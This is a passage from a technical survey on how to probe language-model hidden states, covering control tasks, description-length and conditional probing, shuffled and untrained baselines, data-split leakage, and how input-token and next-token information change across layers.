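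The control has to assign random labels by the feature a probe could use as a shortcut, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Success depends on the state's position, so one control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this second control, so they detect more than position.

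### The case for stronger probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. If the goal is to estimate the mutual information between a hidden state and a label $y$, the expected loss of a probe $q$ on new data splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}(q) = H(y \mid h_l) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_l) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid h_l)\big)\right]$$

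The second part is never negative, so $H(y) - \text{loss}(q)$ can't exceed the true mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate. Suppose the hidden state leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the label. A linear probe with a loss of 0.5 bits underestimates the information by 0.3 bits, while a deep network with a loss of 0.3 bits underestimates it by 0.1.

They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorizing, since learning a language involves memorizing words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that obtains tags by prompting the model reached 74.48% on random tags. This made it look unselective, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Hidden states encode which word is present, so success on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

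The argument about mutual information is correct, but it doesn't help us compare layers, because a perfect probe would find the same mutual information in every complete layer. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about language from such a probe, not about the representation. Their baseline is a fixed vector for each word. In English, the loss on part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT's hidden states and 0.39 bits with the fixed vectors, but in six of the eleven languages BERT did no better than the fixed vectors. A hidden state that identifies its word contains at least as much information as the word's fixed vector, so those results must reflect probes that failed to learn enough from limited data. How easily a probe can extract the information therefore still matters, and Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to define ease of extraction more carefully.

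### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) allow a probe of any size, but its score also reflects how hard the task is to learn. In their setup, a sender has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

In their online code, the sender first transmits a small block of labels at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

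$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on them, and $S$ is the number of blocks.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and four possible labels, and encoding the first 100 labels takes 200 bits. A probe that finds a simple rule might then need 0.2 bits for each of the other 900 labels, for a total of 380 bits. A probe that has to memorize might need 1.5 bits for each of the next 400 labels and 0.2 bits for each of the last 500, for a total of 900 bits. Both probes end with the same loss, but the second needs 400 more examples to reach it.

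With a large probe on ELMo, accuracy and description length gave different pictures:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to send. The probe was more accurate on the random tags at this layer in eight of ten probe settings, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

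Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that the method still requires choosing a family of probes, and that the penalty for complexity plays a role similar to that choice.

### What practice has kept

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be, but they largely agree that it needs a control. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes.

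Researchers still use strong probes alongside such controls. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicts DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from its hidden states. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy, while a probe with attention, which can combine the states of many tokens, reached 87.98%. With random labels, the attention probe reached 28.24%. A study limited to linear probes would have missed most of the information about the answer in these states.

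### Shuffled pairs

The simplest control shuffles which target goes with which hidden state. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models sort examples into three classes with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. After shuffling, the average accuracy is 0.332, about what guessing would give.

This result shows that the score depends on the correct pairing, but it doesn't measure memorization. A probe can memorize shuffled labels perfectly and still fail on new examples, because nothing it memorized applies to them. Control tasks therefore attach random labels to words, so that what the probe memorized still applies when the same words appear in the test text.

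Repeating the shuffle shows how high a score can get by chance. If $B$ shuffled runs all score below the real one, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$. *Learning to Read Out* uses 20 shuffles in one analysis, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. It swaps labels only among tokens with similar frequency, length and other surface features. Those features stay as informative as before, so they can't explain a higher score with the real labels. Similar matching would help with the frequency effects in the Jacobian lens.

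*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows why a probe should be compared with a probe on another model as well as with shuffled labels. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicts which prompts will lead that model to give an unusual type of response. Its accuracy rises from 0.63 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.866, and from layer 16 on it is higher than in all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But a probe on a much smaller model that never gave such responses reaches 0.72, because the prompts that lead to them are more ambiguous. The gap of about 14 points is therefore better evidence about the large model than the distance from chance, although the large model may just represent the same ambiguity in more detail.

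### Untrained networks

Alain and Bengio's probes on handwritten digits showed that random layers can make information easier to extract. Hewitt and Liang found the same for language. Part-of-speech accuracy was 96.3% with an untrained network on top of ELMo's embeddings, almost as high as the 96.6% with ELMo's trained second layer. Their selectivity differed more, at 20.6 and 31.4 respectively.

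Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, sending the labels took 462 kilobits with the embeddings alone, 294 with the second random layer and 216 with the second trained layer. Random weights also mix in information from neighboring words, so much of the improvement over the embeddings came from this mixing.

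*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a probe predicts the sentiment of movie reviews better than chance from the hidden states of a BERT model with random weights. The paper recommends comparisons with several kinds of altered networks, including ones with a single block of layers reset. It also suggests rotating the hidden states at random. This would be a useful control for the logit lens, which applies a fixed matrix, but not for an ordinary linear probe, which can learn to undo the rotation.

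How well an untrained network should score depends on whether we use its hidden states to predict outputs or inputs. To test a readout of the trained model's output, we should pair the untrained network's hidden states with the *trained* model's predictions, because the untrained model's own predictions are a different target. For input recovery, the untrained network may well do better than the trained one. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman in which word identity was easiest to read from untrained layers, so a high recovery score isn't a sign of learning.

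### What a layer adds to the current token

The current-token baseline is meant to measure how much a hidden state $h_l$ contributes beyond the token embedding $e$. Subtracting the embedding probe's score from the hidden-state probe's score can give the wrong answer. The blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* describes a hypothetical layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one, as when "record" is a verb. A probe on the embeddings tags 75% of the words correctly, and a probe on the layer tags 25%. The difference of −50 percentage points suggests that the layer adds nothing, although it supplies exactly the tags that the embeddings miss.

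Conditional probing avoids this by giving the second probe both $e$ and $h_l$, so the gain is $\text{loss}_{\mathcal{V}}(e) - \text{loss}_{\mathcal{V}}(e, h_l)$. To keep the two probes the same size, Hewitt and colleagues replace $h_l$ with zeros in the baseline. In the blog's example, which uses accuracy instead of loss, the combined probe gets every word right and the layer contributes 25 percentage points.

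Conditional probing explains much of the earlier puzzle about ELMo. With separate probes, the first layer gives 0.20 bits more information about part of speech than the embeddings do, and the second gives 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the gains are 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halves the difference between the layers. In RoBERTa, separate probes suggest that part-of-speech information decays in later layers, but conditional probing shows that only the part already available from the embeddings decays. Conditional probing does not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

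A positive gain doesn't always mean that the layer has used context. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings 1, 2 and 3, and only the middle one has the label "yes". A linear probe can't separate the middle token from the other two. A feed-forward step could add a coordinate that is 1 for that token and 0 for the others, which would produce a gain using only the current token. Replacing the embedding with a one-hot vector in the baseline avoids this, because a linear probe can then learn a separate prediction for every token.

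### How many tokens are left?

A study of output length shows several of these baselines at work. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remain in an answer that a model is writing. The table gives the average error for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math problems:

| Predictor | Average error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| The same number at every position (the median) | 70.2 |
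| Probe trained on targets shuffled within each answer | 67.6 |
| Probe trained on targets shuffled across answers | 66.5 |
| Length estimate from the end of the prompt, minus one per token | 44.0 |
| Probe on the current hidden states | 36.6 |

In the run that included the shuffled probes, the real probe's error was 34.5.

Separate probes, each trained on one layer of Qwen3-4B, also predicted the number of tokens remaining in an answer. Their error was high in early layers, fell through the middle of the network and leveled off in the upper third. At layer 0, where the probe sees only the token embedding, the error was far above that of a probe trained on all layers. The layer-0 probe must make the same prediction for "the" at the start of an answer as near its end, so its high error shows that the current token alone doesn't explain the all-layer probe's result. Comparing only these two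 probes would be unfair because the all-layer probe has many times more inputs. But the single-layer probes all have the same number of inputs, and they also improve greatly with depth.

The layer-0 baseline doesn't rule out that a deeper layer does well just by tracking how much the model has already written. The countdown from the prompt controls for this because it uses the exact number of tokens written so far. The hidden-state probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and did worse in five. In most cases, then, the hidden states add information to the estimate from the prompt.

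Simple features of the prompt are also predictive. When the task was to predict an answer's total length before it began, guessing the median gave an error of 58.7 tokens, and the probe's error was 42.3. A regression on the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5, about half of the probe's improvement over the median.

When Qwen3-4B writes "Wait" while correcting itself, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rises by 73 tokens on average. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned to associate the word with long remainders. Running the layer-0 probe on the same tokens as a current-token baseline would help settle this. If its estimate rose just as much, the word alone could explain the effect.

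### Test data that repeats the training data

None of these baselines corrects for a bad data split. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) retracts results from an earlier version. A linear probe had seemed to pick the human-preferred reply 84.5% of the time, but the test examples came from the same pairs as the training examples. After the study split the data by pair and corrected how it shortened long conversations, accuracy was 61.5%.

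The same kind of leak can lower a score. Another of Kirin's probes classified one reply at a time and was right only 21.75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If a pair of replies is split between the training and test sets, the two share nearly all their text but have opposite labels, so a probe that has memorized the training conversation gets the test reply wrong. With the corrections, the accuracy of Kirin's probe was 54.9%.

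Leaks between the training and test sets can also lead to choosing the wrong layer. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), accuracy at layer 8 is 0.244 when near-identical examples appear in both sets and 0.56 when they are kept in the same set. Some datasets are barely affected. When *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) keeps all variants of a problem in the same set, the score for Qwen2.5-3B only changes from 0.995 to 0.996.

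### A checklist for reviewers

Regularization can distort a layer profile even when the data split is sound. The norm of hidden states often grows with depth. If it is eight times as large at a late layer as at layer 0, a probe at layer 0 may need weights eight times as large to produce the same logits, which makes a penalty on squared weights 64 times as large. Using the same penalty strength for all layers can therefore make early layers look uninformative, so researchers should choose the strength separately for each layer on validation data.

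Random seeds matter most when layers have similar scores. Voita and Titov found that ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) but lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%).

| What to check | Symptom if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Training and test data come from different documents, with related examples kept together | The score changes sharply under a grouped split, or falls below chance |
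| Predictors have the same size and number of inputs at every layer | The score on random word labels rises along with the real score |
| Regularization is chosen for each layer | Rescaling the hidden states changes the shape of the profile |
| Results cover several seeds | Layers with similar scores trade places in a new run |
| The best layer is chosen on validation data | The peak shrinks or moves on new documents |
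| Shuffled pairs score at chance | A shuffled score well above chance points to a leak or a scoring error |
| The score is compared with an untrained network | Random weights do nearly as well |
| The score is compared with the current token | Layer 0 does nearly as well as the best layer |

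## Input and output information on the same layers

As a hidden state passes through the layers, it may lose information about the input token and gain information about the next token. To find out where each happens, we can measure both kinds of information at every layer of one model and plot the two profiles together. Researchers have done this with several scores, and their results mostly agree on the direction of both profiles but not on where in the network the main change occurs.

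### Drawing the two profiles

Both predictors should take the same hidden states as input, belong to the same class and train on the same documents. Otherwise, a difference between the profiles may come from the predictors. The scores also need a common unit. For the current token $x$ and the next token $y$, we can measure usable information in bits, which is the loss without the hidden state minus the loss with it.

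These two quantities have different maximums. A perfect readout of the current token has a loss of 0, but we can't expect a readout of the next token to do much better than the model itself. Dividing each quantity by its maximum gives two shares:

$$s_{\text{in}}(l) = \frac{\text{loss}_x(\varnothing) - \text{loss}_x(h_l)}{\text{loss}_x(\varnothing)}, \qquad s_{\text{out}}(l) = \frac{\text{loss}_y(\varnothing) - \text{loss}_y(h_l)}{\text{loss}_y(\varnothing) - \text{loss}_y(\text{model})}$$

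Suppose that guessing without the hidden state costs 10 bits for either target, and that the model's own loss on the next token is 4 bits:

| Layer | Loss, current token | Information | Share | Loss, next token | Information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 bits | 8 bits | 0.80 | 7 bits | 3 bits | 0.50 |
| 9 | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.50 | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.83 |

The input and output profiles meet at layer 9 when measured in bits, but cross somewhere between layers 6 and 9 when expressed as shares. Because the crossing point depends on the scale, it doesn't mark an event in the network. It is safer to look for layers where one profile changes quickly.

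The output profile also needs a horizontal line at the current-token baseline, because only the part above the line requires context.

To compare models of different depths, researchers often replace the layer number with the share of layers completed. This can mislead if some stage of processing always takes the same number of layers, since three layers are 25% of a 12-layer model but only 5% of a 60-layer one.

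### Three training objectives

Voita and colleagues (2019) drew such profiles for three six-layer transformers with the same architecture, training data and initial weights. One learned to predict the next token and another to fill in masked tokens, as BERT does. The third was a translation system's encoder, which passes its hidden states to a separate decoder and predicts no tokens itself.

They collected the hidden states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. At each layer, they grouped nearby states into 10,000 clusters and computed the mutual information between a state's cluster and either the input token or the correct output token. Both profiles therefore have the same unit and the same maximum, because the identity of one of 1,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 1{,}000 \approx 10$ bits.

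In the left-to-right model, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. In the translation encoder, information about the current token fell much less, probably because the decoder needs the word's identity to translate it. In the masked model, this information fell at first and then rose again in the top two layers.

The masked model's prediction explains this return. For that plot, Voita and colleagues left every token in place, so the correct output at each position was the input token. When the input and the correct output are the same token, recovering the input and predicting the output are the same measurement. In a second plot, they used only positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one, and information about the random token fell while information about the original token rose. The overlap between input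 and output may also have helped Brunner and colleagues recover 93% of tokens from BERT's last layer.

Clustering depends on the distances between hidden states, so high-variance coordinates affect it most. If context determines those coordinates, the clusters contain little information about the current token, even when a linear readout could still recover it. A falling profile therefore means the token has less influence on which states lie close together. In this respect, the estimate is more like the token's $R^2$ than a measure of whether the token can be recovered.

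Voita and colleagues checked the result with nearest neighbors. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 of its hidden states with 9,000 from words with similar embeddings, such as "is", "are" and "was". They counted how many of a state's closest neighbors belonged to the same word, and the resulting profiles looked very similar to the original ones. The check avoids the difficulties of estimating mutual information, but it also relies on distances, so it has the same weakness.

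Information about earlier tokens can rise before it falls, unlike information about the current token. In the left-to-right model, hidden states first gained information about the grammatical structure to the left of a word, then later lost it as information about the structure to the right was forming.

### A turn in the first layer

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) compared each layer with the model's input and output. They recorded the hidden states of 128,000 tokens and fitted two linear maps per layer by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. One predicts the token embeddings from the layer's hidden states, and the other predicts the final hidden states from them.

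Instead of scoring the predictions, they measured how much each map rotates. The eigenvalues of a matrix can be complex numbers, and the angle of such a number corresponds to a rotation. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.87 \\ 0.87 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, whose angle is 60 degrees, and it turns every vector by 60 degrees. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has only positive real eigenvalues, so its rotation is 0. Chang and Bergen took the median angle over all eigenvalues of each map.

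In GPT-2 large, the first layer increased the median rotation to the embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees and reduced the rotation to the final states from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. After a single layer, the hidden states were closer in orientation to the output than to the input.

This doesn't mean that most of the input information was gone, since a linear readout can undo a rotation. A small rotation doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. Eigenvalues can also miss a turn altogether. The matrix

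$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 1, so its rotation counts as 0, but it moves the vector $(0, 1)$ to $(5, 1)$, about 79 degrees away. The median rotation describes a change of format, and we need the loss or $R^2$ of the same maps to know how much information survived.

Chang and Bergen also looked for the part of the model that causes the turn. They left the embedding, unembedding and normalization weights intact and searched the rest for a small set that reproduces bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, keeping 0.17% of the searched weights was enough for the model's losses on individual tokens to correlate at 0.959 with those of the bigram model. The first layer's feed-forward step contained more of these weights than any other part of the model.

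In Pythia 160M, such a set of weights produced a similar turn on its own. The first layer raised the rotation to the embeddings from 0 to 47.0 degrees and lowered the rotation to the final states from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees. A random set of the same size had a much smaller effect. Much of the first layer's turn toward the output may therefore come from converting the current token into a prediction of what usually follows it, which requires no context.

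### The previous token and the next

In their study of token erasure, Feucht and colleagues used classifiers to predict the next token as well as the current and previous ones. In Llama-2-7b, next-token accuracy rose through the layers as accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell. All the classifiers had the same form and training data, so we can directly compare their accuracies across layers.

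Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, studied models that divide two jobs, usually done by one vector, between two stacks of layers with separate weights. A state tower stores context for later positions, and a prediction tower reads from it to predict the next token. In the Sequential design, every prediction layer reads the final layer of the state tower. Kim trained linear probes for the previous and next tokens on these models and on an ordinary 12-layer transformer.

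The table gives the probes' losses in nats at the last layer, so a lower number means more usable information:

| Hidden state | Previous token | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3.98 | 3.69 |
| Sequential (12 + 12 layers), state tower | 2.03 | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| Sequential (12 + 12 layers), prediction tower | 4.45 | 3.51 |
| Current token only (bigram model) | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| Untrained transformer | 7.11 | 7.16 |

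The bigram baseline is the same in both columns for a mathematical reason. The uncertainty that remains about each neighbor of the current token is

$$H(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = H(x_{t-1}, x_t) - H(x_t), \qquad H(x_{t+1} \mid x_t) = H(x_t, x_{t+1}) - H(x_t)$$

Pairs of neighboring tokens have the same joint entropy throughout a text, except where the text's statistics change, so the two results agree. We can therefore plot both profiles against a single baseline.

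In the ordinary transformer, the previous-token loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so linearly usable information about the previous token fell by 1.82 nats, or 2.6 bits. The hidden state provided 3.08 nats more of this information than the current token alone at layer 10, but only 1.26 nats more at layer 12.

Such a drop makes sense at the last layer. Attention in layer 12 still uses the output of layer 11 at earlier positions, but only the unembedding uses the output of layer 12. Layer 12 can therefore replace information that is useful only at other positions with information that improves the prediction.

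The two towers divide the jobs as expected under this explanation. The state tower kept its information about the previous token through its top layer, but its next-token loss stayed near the bigram baseline. In the prediction tower, the previous-token loss rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12 while the next-token loss fell. Model size doesn't explain the difference. A version with six layers in each tower, which matches the ordinary transformer in computation and in parameters outside its vocabulary tables, had a previous-token loss of 1.95 in its state tower and a next-token loss of 3.63 in its prediction tower.

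Kim also tested whether the models use the stored information. In the models with separate towers, removing the three state heads that attend most to the previous token raised the loss by 0.095 to 0.202 nats on tokens the models could copy from earlier in the text. Removing control heads raised it by 0.007 to 0.020 nats.

But a layer can keep information that nothing uses. In an earlier design that Kim compares, state and prediction have separate vectors but share weights, and no part of the model uses the output of the top state layer. The previous-token loss at that layer was still only 2.70 nats.

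The probes don't recover all the information in a hidden state. The ordinary transformer's output step reaches a next-token loss of about 2.87 nats, while the probe on the same final state reaches 3.69. The probe does worse even though its task is easier, since it combines all but the 8,192 most common tokens into one class. An error of 0.8 nats is smaller than the jump of 1.82, but large enough to matter when two layers have similar results.

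The current token became harder to read with depth even in the untrained models, so a falling current-token profile doesn't prove that training taught the model to discard its input. Information about the previous token is better evidence of learning, because the trained state towers kept far more of it than the untrained ones.

### How much of the early prediction needs context?

Output information appears very early in some models. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained tuned lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's final prediction. For the two largest models, the match rate after layer 1 was about 20% according to the paper's introduction, but 28% to 33% according to its results section. The logit lens matched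 only about 1% of the time in early layers.

They interpret the contrast as evidence that the first layers place several candidates for the next token in overlapping directions of the hidden state. But they compare the tuned lens only with the logit lens and don't test a current-token baseline, so their results don't show how much of the early score comes from the current token alone.

Results from other models suggest that it could explain a large part. In the Pythia 6.9B results of Gupta and colleagues, the ten most frequent tokens made up about 75% of the tuned lens's predictions at layer 1, and about a fifth of those predictions matched the model's final prediction. These ten tokens alone would therefore give a match at about 0.75 × 0.2 = 15% of positions. When the lens's prediction at layer 1 was a token outside the hundred most frequent, the final prediction was almost always different.

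A lens can also reproduce bigram predictions without any context. Chang and Bergen applied a fitted linear map to the token embeddings and found that its losses correlated with those of a bigram model at 0.936 for Pythia 1B and 0.921 for a retrained GPT-2 Small, but only 0.615 for Pythia 160M. They warn that a tuned lens may therefore produce "intermediate predictions" that the model never makes.

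In the tests of Future Lens on GPT-J, a bigram model matched the model's output 20.1% of the time, although those tests used different text and selected positions. If the current token gave the same accuracy here, it would account for all of the 20% in the introduction and leave 8 to 13 percentage points of the figure in the results section unexplained. One could measure how much the current token accounts for by fitting the same lens at layer 0 and scoring it on the same positions, alongside a table of the most common prediction for each token.

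The current token could also explain why there seem to be several candidates. At layer 1, the final choice was among the lens's top five tokens about twice as often as it was the top token. A bigram model would rank several plausible tokens after "New", such as "York", "Jersey" and "Zealand", so this ratio doesn't show that the layer has combined candidates from the context.

By the middle layers, the tuned lens was correct about 56% of the time, which is probably too often for a current-token baseline to explain. Longer word patterns could still explain much of this accuracy. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), rules based on word-sequence counts matched a model's top token 78% of the time on 100 stories. This figure overstates how well the rules predict, because it uses the best rule for each prediction, selected by comparing the rules with the model's output.

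### Are there three phases?

Lombardo and colleagues also divide the layers into three phases. They write each lens's matrix as the identity plus a correction, and find the directions in the hidden state that the correction changes most. They then compute how similar these directions are in neighboring layers. Similarity rises with depth, stays high, then falls near the end. On average, the three phases cover 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the layers.

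Their procedure for finding the boundaries always returns three phases. It splits the similarity curve at the middle layer, draws a straight line between the ends of each half, and places a boundary where the curve is farthest from the line. We can apply it to a smooth hump with no boundaries, such as $1 - u^2$ with $u$ running from −1 to 1. In the left half, the line is $1 + u$, and the gap between curve and line is

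$$(1 - u^2) - (1 + u) = -u - u^2$$

which is largest at $u = -1/2$, a quarter of the way through. By symmetry, the other boundary is at three quarters, so the phases cover 25%, 50% and 25%. A flatter hump, $1 - u^4$, gives 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. The reported averages lie between the two, so they aren't evidence of sharp transitions.

The comparison across model sizes is stronger evidence, at least for Qwen2.5. In that family, each extra layer of depth adds about 0.89 layers to the middle phase and almost none to the last, whereas a hump that kept its shape would lengthen all three phases together. In OLMo2, each extra layer adds 0.62 layers to the middle phase, close to what the flatter hump would give.

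The directions are also hard to interpret. The lens doesn't need to correct any part of the prediction that is already in the format the unembedding needs, so that part won't show up among the directions even though it contains information about the output. Near the end of the model, where the corrections become small, noise in the fit could also make the selected directions vary more.

### Layers for other tasks

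A researcher may want to use a hidden state to predict some property of the text other than the input or output. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) used the hidden states of every layer for 32 tasks of classifying, grouping and ranking texts. The models included transformers trained to predict the next token, BERT, and Mamba, which has no attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The absolute improvement was between 2% and 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

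Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores slightly favors intermediate layers. But middle layers also do well in the curves averaged over all 32 tasks, which is less likely to be due to chance. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialized for its training task, while middle layers keep relevant information and drop low-level detail.

This is compatible with the input and output profiles. The topic of a text is neither the current token nor the next one, so its profile can peak at a layer where neither of the others does. Researchers who want to sort texts by topic should therefore measure topic information directly instead of choosing a layer from the other two profiles.

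Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the hidden states of a prompt spread over different directions. They stack the states as rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$. In the version they mostly use, the score is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Four equally strong directions give $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats, and a single direction gives 0. In models trained to predict the next token, the researchers found that this value drops markedly in the middle layers, which they describe as compression.

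Lombardo and colleagues found no such drop in most of their models, where a related measure, the effective rank, increased in the early layers and then stayed stable. The two studies used different models, but the measure may also contribute to the different results, because one very long vector can dominate the score for a single prompt. Suppose 100 tokens have orthogonal hidden states of length 1, so that $S$ is 4.6 nats. Adding a first token with an orthogonal state of length 50 lowers $S$ to 0.34, although the other states haven't changed. Recomputing both measures without such vectors would show whether the middle layers compress the rest of the text.

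### Where the change happens

Chang and Bergen found a large rotation in the first layer, whereas Feucht and colleagues found that their classifiers' accuracy at identifying the current token fell only gradually across layers. These results are compatible because a classifier fitted to each layer can undo a rotation. The first layer may change how the token's identity is encoded, while later layers gradually make it harder to decode.

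The results on the previous token are harder to reconcile. In Kim's transformer, most of the loss came in the last two layers, whereas accuracy in Llama-2-7b declined more smoothly. Two of the 12 layers in Kim's model correspond to about five of Llama's 32, so the same change could look more gradual in the deeper model. The studies also use different scores, and a probe can become less confident without changing its top token. Running Kim's probes on models of several depths would help separate these explanations.

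Information about the current token generally declines through the layers. The exception is a partial recovery that Rizwan and colleagues found in later layers of Llama and Gemma models. Voita and colleagues saw a steady decline in their left-to-right model. The results could differ because that model had only six layers, or because Voita and colleagues used a clustering estimate, which tracks prominent differences between hidden states, while Rizwan and colleagues used a fitted map.

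The layer at which output information appears depends on whether we look for when a prediction becomes readable or when it becomes hard to change. Gupta and colleagues tested when it becomes hard to change in Pythia 6.9B. They copied the hidden state at the answer position of a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch occurred at about the depth where the tuned lens began to rank all the valid options at the top.

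After an early transplant, attention in the remaining layers can still bring in information about the multiple-choice question from the other positions and replace what the transplanted state contained. A prediction that can be read from the first layers can therefore have little effect on the final answer.

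## What each direction can and cannot show

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers built from independent signals, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The signal $a$ identifies the current token, and $b$ is what the model needs to predict the next one. Suppose also that the layer stores $a$ at ten times the size of $b$:

$$h = (10a,\; b)$$

The two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. If we know the token, we can predict the first coordinate exactly, but our best guess for the second is its average, 0. The token therefore explains $100/101$, or 99%, of the variance. A readout can still recover $b$ perfectly from the sign of the second coordinate.

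With the sizes reversed, $h = (a, 10b)$, the token explains only $1/101$, or 1%, of the variance. But the sign of the first coordinate still identifies the token every time. The table adds two variations, one that deletes $b$ and one that adds 98 independent context features, $c_1$ to $c_{98}$, which are also 1 or −1:

| Hidden state | Variance explained by the token | Accuracy for $b$ | Accuracy for $a$ |
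|---|---|---|---|
| $(10a, b)$ | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| $(a, 10b)$ | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| $(10a, 0)$ | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| $(a, b, c_1, \dots, c_{98})$ | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Deleting $b$ from the first state removes all its information about the next token, but the explained variance rises only from 99% to 100%. Adding 98 features changes neither readout. A readout shows that information is present in a usable format, but not how much else the state contains. Token-to-state prediction covers the whole vector without showing which parts matter.

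Whitening would give 50% for both of the first two states, but a coordinate that no later layer uses would still count as much as one that determines the output.

Scale can affect a readout's accuracy if the hidden states are noisy. With normal noise of standard deviation 1 on each coordinate, the sign of the second coordinate would give the wrong $b$ about 16% of the time in $(10a, b)$ but almost never in $(a, 10b)$.

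### Encoding and decoding models in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same choice of direction when they analyze brain recordings. An encoding model predicts brain activity from a stimulus, much as token-to-state prediction predicts a hidden state from a token. A decoding model predicts the stimulus or the person's behavior from brain activity. Predicting the stimulus corresponds to input recovery, and predicting behavior corresponds to output readouts.

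Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a linear decoder that tells whether a person is looking at a particular cat photo or a particular dog photo. Success shows that the two photos produce different activity. But the decoder would also succeed on recordings from the retina, where cells respond to light and don't separate cats from dogs. Adding photos doesn't solve this if the decoder is trained and tested on the same ones, because it can learn each photo separately. To show that the activity distinguishes cats from dogs in general, the decoder has to work on photos of new cats and dogs. Control tasks test part-of-speech probes for a similar problem.

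They consider encoding models a stronger constraint on theories of the brain than decoding models, because an encoding model has to predict the whole pattern of activity. Finding that one model predicts better than chance still rules out little, so they recommend comparing many models. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare methods from neuroscience and AI interpretability, and find that encoding models are comparatively rare in interpretability. They see encoding models as a way to measure how much of a layer's variance known features leave unexplained.

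The weights of a decoder are also easy to misread. Suppose one measurement is $s + n$, a signal plus noise, and another is only the noise, $n$. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first:

$$(s + n) - n = s$$

The second measurement gets a weight of −1 although it contains no information about $s$. Similarly, a readout can put a large weight on a hidden-state coordinate that is unrelated to the readout's target. The next layer might need that coordinate for the same reason, so the coordinate isn't necessarily irrelevant to the model, but its large weight doesn't show where the information is.

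### Causal and anti-causal directions

A prediction is causal if it predicts an effect from its cause, and anti-causal if it does the reverse. In a network, the token affects the hidden state, which affects the output. Predicting the hidden state from the token, or the output from the hidden state, is therefore causal, while recovering the input token from the hidden state is anti-causal.

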